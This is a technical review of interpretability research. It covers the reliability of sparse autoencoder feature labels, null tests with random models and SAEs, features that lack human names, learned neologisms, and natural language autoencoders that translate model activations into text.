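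### Tests on newly written texts

Another way to catch a broad label is to write texts that fit it and see whether the feature responds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, described as instructions for web development. Texts written from that description did not activate the feature. A better description was code in the programming language Dart, with objects such as "package:flutter". Texts written from this description activated the feature more strongly than any example on Neuronpedia. The case was chosen to promote the paper's own labelling method, so we can't infer from it how common such labels are.

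Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to features that seem to track reasoning. Reasoning text tends to contain certain cue words, and they argue that the sparsity penalty may favour features for these words over features for reasoning itself, which is much more varied. They test the features by inserting tokens into text without reasoning and by having a language model write counterexamples. If a few inserted words are enough to activate a "reasoning" feature, the label is wrong, even if it predicts the feature's activity well on ordinary text.

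When a feature does not activate on a text written from its label, the problem could be with either the label or the feature. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short texts that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some labels were too general.

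They applied the method to a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least half of the texts that resembled their own examples. For 23 of them, sensitivity was 0.2 or less.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had annotators compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Absorption could cause such failures. The feature might also depend on a condition that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini could detect.

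Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. These averages exclude features that have fewer than fifteen activating texts in a sample of two million tokens, or that stop responding when those texts are cut to about twenty tokens. In the million-feature dictionaries, 79% of features were excluded, so very little is known about the sensitivity of rare features or of those that depend on a long context.

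### One neuron, three meanings

The clearest case of labels that fit only the sample predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221. These questions asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton, so "song titles" would have been a natural label.

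They then ran passages from Wikipedia through the same model. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 began with dates and described events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each of the three sets had a clear pattern, but the patterns were unrelated.

To find out how common this was, the researchers took sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Each set contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, those that most strongly activated a random direction, or sentences chosen at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random selections, so a random direction was as easy to name as a neuron. Across the datasets,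 a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

The illusion arises partly from the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different dataset yields a different group of neighbours. A few unusual sentences appeared repeatedly, including a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric that was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But removing the most extreme 10% of sentences did not remove the illusion. Annotators also contributed, since some found patterns nearly three times as often as others.

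A detection score could have missed the mistake. The label "song titles" could score well if it was both derived from and tested on Quora questions. Testing the label on Wikipedia and novels would have exposed the mistake, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

They also found some directions with a consistent meaning. For each neuron, they sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly each sentence activated it, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7% by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs had the same trend in all four datasets, though chance alone would produce almost none.

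SAE features should be less prone to this illusion than BERT's neurons, because they are inactive on most inputs and have fewer examples to choose from. Evidence also suggests that people see real patterns in them without labels. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to pick out the one text that didn't belong among texts that activated a feature. They succeeded 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Their success rate was 78% when the texts came from the top tenth of the feature's activity, and still above chance at the weakest levels. But people also found patterns along random directions in BERT, so a visible pattern doesn't show that training produced it.

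### SAEs trained on random models

A null test applies a method where there should be nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and prepared several versions of each:

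| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Fully randomised | Replaced all weights with random numbers of similar size |
| Partly randomised | Did the same, but kept the trained word embeddings |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time it occurred |

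For each SAE, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled 100 random features and judged the labels. Heap and colleagues mainly used fuzzing, a score related to detection. The judge reads texts with some tokens marked and predicts whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. The researchers report the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

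In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher. This fits the comparison on Pythia-70M by Mueller, Bau and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues could also tell trained from random one-layer models by their scores. Heap and colleagues suspect that the larger SAEs used for larger models have more specific features, which are easier to label in every version.

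The labels from the random models were probably accurate. Even in a random network, a token such as "cat" has the same embedding every time it occurs. The network scrambles this embedding, but two occurrences of "cat" still end up closer to each other than to most other tokens. Any one word is also absent from most positions in a text, which makes it the kind of rare, recurring pattern that an SAE picks out. The SAE can therefore learn a "cat" feature with a correct label and an excellent score. The scores collapsed in the control, which removes this consistency by giving "cat" a different embedding each time.

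Heap and colleagues discuss two versions of this explanation. Text may already consist of many rare elements that a random network preserves, or the network may make its activations sparser than its input. They show with small artificial examples that both are plausible, but they don't determine which one is responsible.

They did find a difference that the scores missed when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of zero, and the entropy grows as more tokens share the activity. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, whereas in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. A score could therefore be equally high for a feature that represents the word "cat" and one that represents sarcastic praise,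 although only the second would be evidence that the model had learned anything. However, entropy is a crude measure of abstraction. The control had the highest entropy of all because its features responded to noise.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the SAE instead. In their main experiment, they trained SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active at a time, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had fixed random decoder directions. The second had fixed random encoder weights, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each feature became active. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, decoder directions started random and could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points.

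In the paper's main comparison, the restricted SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The probing test picks the single feature that best predicts a property of a text, such as its language or topic, and measures the prediction's accuracy. The editing test swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French.

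These figures come from different versions, and the soft-frozen one is less random than its name suggests. A direction of length 1 that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with a random vector $u$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,u + 0.6\,v$$

where $v$ is any direction at right angles to $u$. Training is free to choose $v$, and the feature's direction then has a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of lying close to any given true feature. That is correct if "close" means exact alignment, but a feature may be useful with much less.

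The fully frozen versions are a better test. The paper's results for one SAE design, averaged over three runs, are:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fully frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance measures reconstruction, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Fully frozen directions did much worse than learned ones on reconstruction and editing. The editing gap is larger than it looks, because the score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing fails on the first and succeeds on the second, so it scores about 0.5. One frozen SAE trained on a Llama model reconstructed nothing and still scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, fully frozen directions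 raised the score about a quarter as much as learned ones did.

This also affects the results for a later layer of Gemma and for Llama, where ordinary SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 for editing. The frozen versions scored close to that, but an SAE that did nothing would too.

A further experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests that even a small learned component gives soft-frozen directions most of their gain in editing score over fully frozen ones. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95 cut the freely chosen part of the direction from 0.6 to 0.44 and then 0.31, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.71 and then 0.68. Fully frozen directions from the same random starting distribution scored 0.56.

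The probing result is better supported. Fully frozen directions scored only 0.03 below ordinary ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and it is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between single runs of this test. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 features will match almost any property by chance.

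Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to correct for such chance matches. If none of a dictionary's 32,768 features were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a 5% significance test for it. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active features of a Pythia-70M dictionary and gave each an artificial double, with the same correlations to the other features but no information about sentiment. Only 129 predicted the sentiment of film reviews sufficiently better than their doubles. Enkhbayar describes the rest as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a feature for French text would fail this test and could still be a good feature.

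A detection score depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen encoder is the relevant comparison for interpretability. In the versions with frozen and soft-frozen directions, the encoder was still trained. Their high scores show that a feature can have a good label while its direction is largely random, but not that random patterns of activity are easy to name. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, while ordinary SAEs averaged 0.90.

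Still, 30% is a lot for random weights. The restricted versions produced features with labels such as words for kindness and terms for measurement. Results on BERT suggest a reason. A trained model places related texts near each other, so a random direction with a high enough threshold can pick out a group of related texts. The good labels would then describe something the model had learned, even though the SAE had learned very little.

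### Tests where the true features are known

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation contained about 20 of these directions, and the SAEs had the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k SAEs recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three designs recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

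The contrast was starker when all directions were equally common. Top-k recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, had a close match (a similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200. BatchTopK still explained about two thirds of the variance, so reconstruction scores can look respectable even when almost every feature is wrong.

The researchers say that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their directions occurred independently of one another. But their test is harder than a real model in one respect, because 20 active directions in 100 dimensions create a lot of interference. If the directions are random and equally strong, the typical interference is $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45 of the signal's strength, compared with about 0.26 for 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The 7% to 9% figure is good evidence against relying on reconstruction, but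 a poor estimate of how many features a real SAE gets right. Top-k's advantage also did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions came about as close to the ordinary version as frozen versions of other designs did to theirs.

Explained variance can mislead even more in some real models. In the middle layers of many language models, a few entries of the activation take enormous values on certain tokens, often regardless of what the text is about. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that up to 99.9% of the variance then lies along a single direction. If that direction accounts for a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

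$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, the SAEs left about 0.04% of the total variance unexplained. They left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, a proportion roughly 890 times as large.

The same dominant direction distorts scores of feature importance. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each run had rebuilt the dominant direction from a different set of features. When the researchers removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 had a match in the affected models. Whatever its label, a feature may therefore rank near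 the top because of how one run divided up a single direction.

Other scores do contain information about the true features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known directions and compared their probing scores with how well they had recovered those directions. When the probe predicted a single true feature from the best single learned feature, the rank correlation was 0.70 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the SAEs identically). But when the probe could use sixteen learned features, nearly every SAE exceeded 0.99 accuracy, although the average similarity between true and learned directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another score in *SAEBench*, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 imperfect ones. Chanin could not test detection scores this way, because artificial directions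 have no meaning for a label to describe.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Heap and colleagues likewise recommend routinely comparing SAE results with those from random models, and they call for measures of how abstract a feature is.

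## Features for which people have no word

Some features may be hard to label because people lack a concept for them, although researchers often blame a low score on the labeller or the dictionary. Someone who calls a feature unnameable could mean that describing it takes a sentence because no word for it exists, that only a formula or a set of examples can convey it, or that it has no short description of any kind. There is good evidence that some features need a sentence, and some evidence that others need a formula or examples. It is much harder to show that a feature has no short description, because a person who sees no pattern may have missed it.

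### A sentence where no word exists

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, checked which features in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary were active on the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* where the narrator is "growing grim". Four features contributed noticeably. One responded to forms of "grow" and another to the ending "-ing". A third had the human label "Physical/human-body-related verbs", while Claude described it as responding to physical actions involving force or effort.

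Neither label fits well. The feature's top examples include "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. English has no everyday word for such verbs, but this description is short and easy to apply.

Grindrod also drew 25 random features from Gemma Scope, one of which was labelled "negative values associated with companies or medical interventions". The label alone doesn't show whether this is a single category that the model uses and people don't, or two unrelated patterns that the labeller joined with "or".

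### When only a formula or examples will do

Neuroscience has a well-known case in which a formula works better than words. Neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, respond to small patches of stripes. Neuroscientists describe their preferences with Gabor functions. For upright stripes, a simple version is:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\,\cos(2\pi x/\lambda)$$

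Here $x$ and $y$ give the position in the image, $\lambda$ is the distance from one stripe to the next, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the stripes fade towards the edge of the patch. The phrase "fine upright stripes" describes the pattern roughly, but the formula also predicts how the response changes as the stripes get wider.

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, tested how well words can describe what neurons respond to. A language model described the images that most activated or most suppressed each of several hundred neurons in macaque monkeys, and an image generator drew new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers then tested these pictures on "digital twins", which are artificial networks trained to predict the neurons' responses. In both V1 and V4, a later visual area, pictures of what activates a neuron worked for 96% of neurons, meaning that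 the best picture activated the twin more than 95% of natural images did. Pictures of what suppresses a neuron worked for 98% of the V4 neurons tested but only 57% of those in V1, where random images worked for 24%.

Words could therefore activate even the neurons that have a formula, and they failed mainly at suppression. Lad and colleagues do not determine the cause. Language may be too coarse, training text may rarely mention such details, or the image generator may be unable to draw them.

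A language model could also have features that make little sense one at a time, even if a dictionary recovered them perfectly. In a one-layer model like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the next word is nearly linear. Suppose the text describes the weather and the next word is "pleasant" or "unpleasant". If the feature has strength $a$, then:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{pleasant})}{P(\text{unpleasant})} = c + k\,a$$

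The constant $k$ belongs to the feature, and $c$ comes from everything else in the model. As $a$ grows, the left side either only rises or only falls. But weather gets more pleasant as the temperature rises to about 22 degrees and less pleasant above that, so one feature whose strength is the temperature can't produce the right predictions.

Two features together can make a model's score for the word "pleasant" rise with temperature and then fall. Suppose the first feature's strength is the number of degrees above 10, and it adds 0.5 to the score per degree. The second feature's strength is the number of degrees above 22, and it subtracts 1 per degree. The score then rises until 22 degrees, falls afterwards, and is back where it started by 34 degrees. A labeller who looked only at the first feature would find that it promotes "pleasant" but that its strongest examples include heatwaves. That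 combination is baffling without the second feature, even though nothing is wrong with the dictionary. In deeper models, later layers can make a feature's effect nonlinear, so the problem applies most directly to features near the output. The argument shows that such features are possible, but not how common they are.

Other concepts may be easier to teach with examples than to define. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the game by playing against itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They searched for directions in the network that separate the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. Among these directions $v$, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, to leave out irrelevant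 information.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" kept only the AlphaZero concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that it helped another AI system that didn't already have it, and new, meaning that its direction contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

Schut and colleagues illustrated each concept with chess positions, rather than trying to name it, and showed the positions to four top grandmasters. The players first tried to find the best moves themselves, then studied AlphaZero's choices. All four became better at finding AlphaZero's moves. In one position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to the back rank to begin shifting its pieces to the other side of the board.

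A sentence can describe that plan, but the players had to learn from the examples when such a plan is right, and chess players have no name for that. The study had only four players and compared them with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The players may also have learned a different rule that happens to give the same moves in the test positions, which would be another case of aliasing.

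### Features that nobody can describe

The most recent large count of poorly described features comes from *DECODE*. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Well explained | Labels missed a visible pattern | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 51% | 5% | 43% |
| Expert 2 | 46% | 9% | 45% |
| Expert 3 | 45% | 9% | 46% |

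The remaining features, fewer than 0.5%, came from pairs that split one concept arbitrarily, much like the "starts with S" feature that missed "short".

*DECODE* attributes the features with no coherent pattern to the dictionary. If that is right, better labelling would fix few of the failures. But the percentages are uncertain, because each expert judged only about 100 features by hand and a classifier extended these verdicts to the rest. One of the researchers behind the tool later labelled 233 of the features more slowly as a reference. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' own verdicts agreed with this reference at 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's at only 0.23 to 0.29. The tool also set aside features with low label scores, using a default cutoff chosen to divide the features roughly in half, which may help explain why about half of them failed. Leaving out the arbitrary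 splits, the experts found no pattern in 26% to 29% of the features they judged by hand, though these features were not a random sample.

A judgment of "no coherent pattern" also depends on the person making it. One expert rejected the suggested label "missing" for a feature after finding few matching examples, then accepted it after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted". A feature that tracked something real but unfamiliar to people would be put in the same "no coherent pattern" group as one that tracked nothing. *DECODE* acknowledges that this group may include features with several meanings and features best described by their effect on the output.

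One way to find the cause of a low label score is to look for cases where other explanations can be ruled out. Tian and colleagues inspected eight features with label scores of 0.6 or less but a sensitivity of at least 0.8, and most looked interpretable. The language model had reproduced the pattern in its imitation texts, so the label or the scoring was probably at fault.

Delisle and Tan left each model unchanged but removed the dominant direction before training the dictionary. The label scores of the 100 most important features rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen 2.5 7B, whichever of two language models wrote the labels, so the dictionary was part of the problem in those models. But the change is not a general remedy, because scores fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

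If a feature fails a test that uses no labels, a badly worded label can't be the reason. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used an odd-one-out test, like the one people took for text features, on a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. For 61 of 141 features, accuracy was significantly better than chance. Each of the other 80 may have no pattern, a pattern that biologists haven't recognised, or a recognisable pattern that the test missed because it had only 24 to 54 trials per feature.

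To show that a feature has no short description, researchers would need to find one that reappears when they repeat the training and has a consistent effect on the model's output, but that every labeller fails to describe briefly. None of these studies searched for such a feature.

### Whether to expect human concepts at all

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it would be surprising if every feature matched a human concept. Smith considers it well supported that networks represent many things as directions. People often confuse this claim with what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, that a network's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a simple meaning that people can understand on its own. Even if a network stored everything along directions, many of those directions could match no human concept.

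Smith's example is a loop counter. A program that repeats a step five times needs a variable to keep count, and a network might have something similar. The counter's value needn't correspond to anything in the text or the answer, so the passages that activate it most could look random. This is a good argument against labelling features from their inputs alone, but a weaker example of an alien concept, since anyone who worked out the procedure would call the variable a counter.

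Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can vary. In small Pythia models, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural when the model was choosing a verb. But the text that activated these features most strongly across a large dataset suggested something narrower. Both descriptions could be right, so a single permanent label is misleading.

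Grindrod compares dictionary learning to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and you could rebuild all the words from a limited stock of them, but the columns would have no meaning. Similarly, a dictionary that rebuilds activations well needn't consist of meaningful parts.

Some knowledge may not be stored as a variable. If AlphaZero prefers a move because a very long search favoured it, there may be no direction in the network that represents the reason. In that case, even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would omit it. Smith describes this using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule that is written nowhere inside it. Smith mainly argues against the plan to make an AI system safe by listing all its features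 and checking each one, but accepts that looking for particular worrying features can still be useful.

Other researchers expect capable models to arrive at much the same concepts as people. John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away from it. To predict how a gas pushes on a piston, you need its pressure, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth claims that the world determines which summaries of this kind are useful, so very different minds will find roughly the same ones. He also claims that these include most everyday human concepts.

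Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something similar in 2024, arguing that neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". One of their reasons is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have less room to differ. They found that better language models agreed more with vision models about which things are similar. But the agreement reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

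Models could converge with one another without converging with people. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to photographs so that an image classifier mistook each one for the next class on a list of ten. They then relabelled the photographs to match the mistake, so that every picture of a dog, for example, had the label "frog". To a person, all the labels were wrong. But a new classifier trained only on these pictures got 44% of ordinary test photographs right. Guessing would have given 10%, and a classifier that relied on what people see in the training pictures would have got 0%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that do help to predict the class.

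The researchers called these patterns non-robust features, because a small change to the image can reverse them. They are the best evidence so far for useful patterns without a short description, although they are patterns in images, not entries in a learned dictionary. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that these features were much less useful to models trained by other methods, such as filling in missing parts of an image, which makes them look less universal. In the same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered images and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image altered towards "cat" more often than chance, so human vision is at least slightly sensitive to such changes.

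### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend systematically inventing words for things that models represent and people have no word for. They expect this gap in vocabulary to widen as AI systems surpass people, and they reject the idea that larger models will close it by themselves. They accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but argue that people need short words they can reuse and combine, as "house" gives "houseboat" and "courthouse".

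They also see new words as a guard against confirmation bias. OpenAI once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Calling it something like "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that it may differ from what they mean by sentiment. Such names would help with many of the misleading labels described so far, but they would also be less informative.

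Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim teach a model a new word by adding one token to its vocabulary and training only that token's embedding. They train it on prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Their first word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma, an open Google model, never kept to these lengths when asked in plain English, but often did when the request used the new word.

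The second word meant "diverse". When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen answer. Guessing uniformly at random gives a 69% chance after ten guesses and over 99% after forty. With the new word, Gemma's guesses varied much more and its chance of success rose substantially.

Both experiments teach a model something that people already have words for. A third tried to capture in a word Gemma's own standard for a good response. The researchers trained the word on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. Asking for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, and ordinary words describe it fairly well, since the higher-rated answers were effusive and the lower-rated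 ones were sometimes refusals.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask whether a model can explain the words it has learned. They trained words for seven behaviours in a small Gemma 3 model, then asked it for synonyms and for answers to a questionnaire about each word. Another model condensed the answers into a long description. To test an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word. The table gives the share of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training examples that each version closed:

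| Behaviour | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, a paragraph did almost as well as the new word, while a single existing word did much worse. This fits the view that many concepts take a sentence or more to describe. But the researchers had picked behaviours that people can easily describe, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that people lack.

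A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The one for wrong answers instructed the model to be confused or unhelpful, reply with random words or characters, and make spelling mistakes. A judge rated the resulting answers as even more wrong than the training examples. But "garbled" and "incorrect" are different concepts, and the test can't distinguish them because both kinds of answer get high ratings for wrongness.

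Some of the synonyms worked on models but made no sense to people. Gemma had learned a new word that meant one-sentence answers, and it gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model that had never learned the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. People wouldn't guess that "lack" means "brief", so a labeller who took a model's own description literally could be misled.

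One further concept came closer to something people have no word for. It was defined by a formula, which covers any response to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a log probability at least 0.03 higher than that of a reference response. When Gemma was given five examples, 28% of its responses met the definition, compared with 67% when it was given a trained word.

### Searching for concepts nobody specified

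In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recommend using dictionaries to look for concepts that people haven't thought of. The group includes the three researchers behind the theory of atomic features. The paper points out that SAEs have done poorly in tasks where someone specifies the concept in advance. In one evaluation with 113 classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. In another, prompting a model to include a concept worked better than steering it with an SAE feature.

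Some researchers argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more useful when the goal is to discover a concept that nobody specified in advance. Suppose we want to know what makes people click on a headline. We can train an SAE on embeddings of headlines, select the features that predict clicks, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". This procedure produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

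Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have specified it beforehand as the answer. In practice, they define a concept by its description in natural language. Their example is "surprise", which everyone understands but which a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. The method can therefore find unexpected uses of familiar concepts, but a feature that predicts clicks and can't be described in words never becomes a hypothesis.

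Relying on descriptions also protects the method from bad labels. Researchers can mark which headlines fit a feature's description and test whether that predicts clicks, without using the feature again. If the label is wrong, the prediction will probably fail. Researchers could also use such failures to look for unnamed concepts. If a feature predicts clicks on new headlines much better than its description does, the description has left something out. The missing part may be ordinary, such as a second topic that the labeller overlooked, but if several labellers can't write a description that predicts about as well as the feature, the feature is a good candidate for a concept that people don't yet have.

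## Translating activations into ordinary language

Researchers can also look for unnamed concepts in whole activations instead of single features. Several methods from 2026 turn an activation into ordinary words, and one of them also tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. If everything in an activation could be put into words, a good enough translation would lose nothing. Current translations lose a fair amount, and the information they keep doesn't always depend on the words being true.

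### From an activation to text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic developed to audit its models. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) encodes an activation and then rebuilds it, but the code is English text, under 500 tokens long, instead of a list of feature strengths.

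An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt to describe an activation, which replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The second model, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

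Unmodified copies of a model can't do this. They were never trained on inputs with a late-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activations from the summaries.

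The second stage of training uses no summaries. The verbalizer writes a text $z$ for an activation $h$, the reconstructor produces an estimate $R(z)$, and training tries to make the average squared error small:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer to write texts that lead to small reconstruction errors, while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the warm start. $L$ itself does not require the text to be readable or true.

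The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar h$ is the average activation:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose a model has only four activations, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all equally common. Their average is (0, 0), so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. If every reconstruction has the right length but points 37 degrees away from the original, such as (0.8, 0.6) for (1, 0), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4 and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.6. At 26 degrees, the FVE is 0.8.

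The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. After the second stage, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Right in theme, wrong in detail

Some translations led to discoveries that the researchers could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA texts for these conversations mentioned the language well before the model used it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and found such examples in the data.

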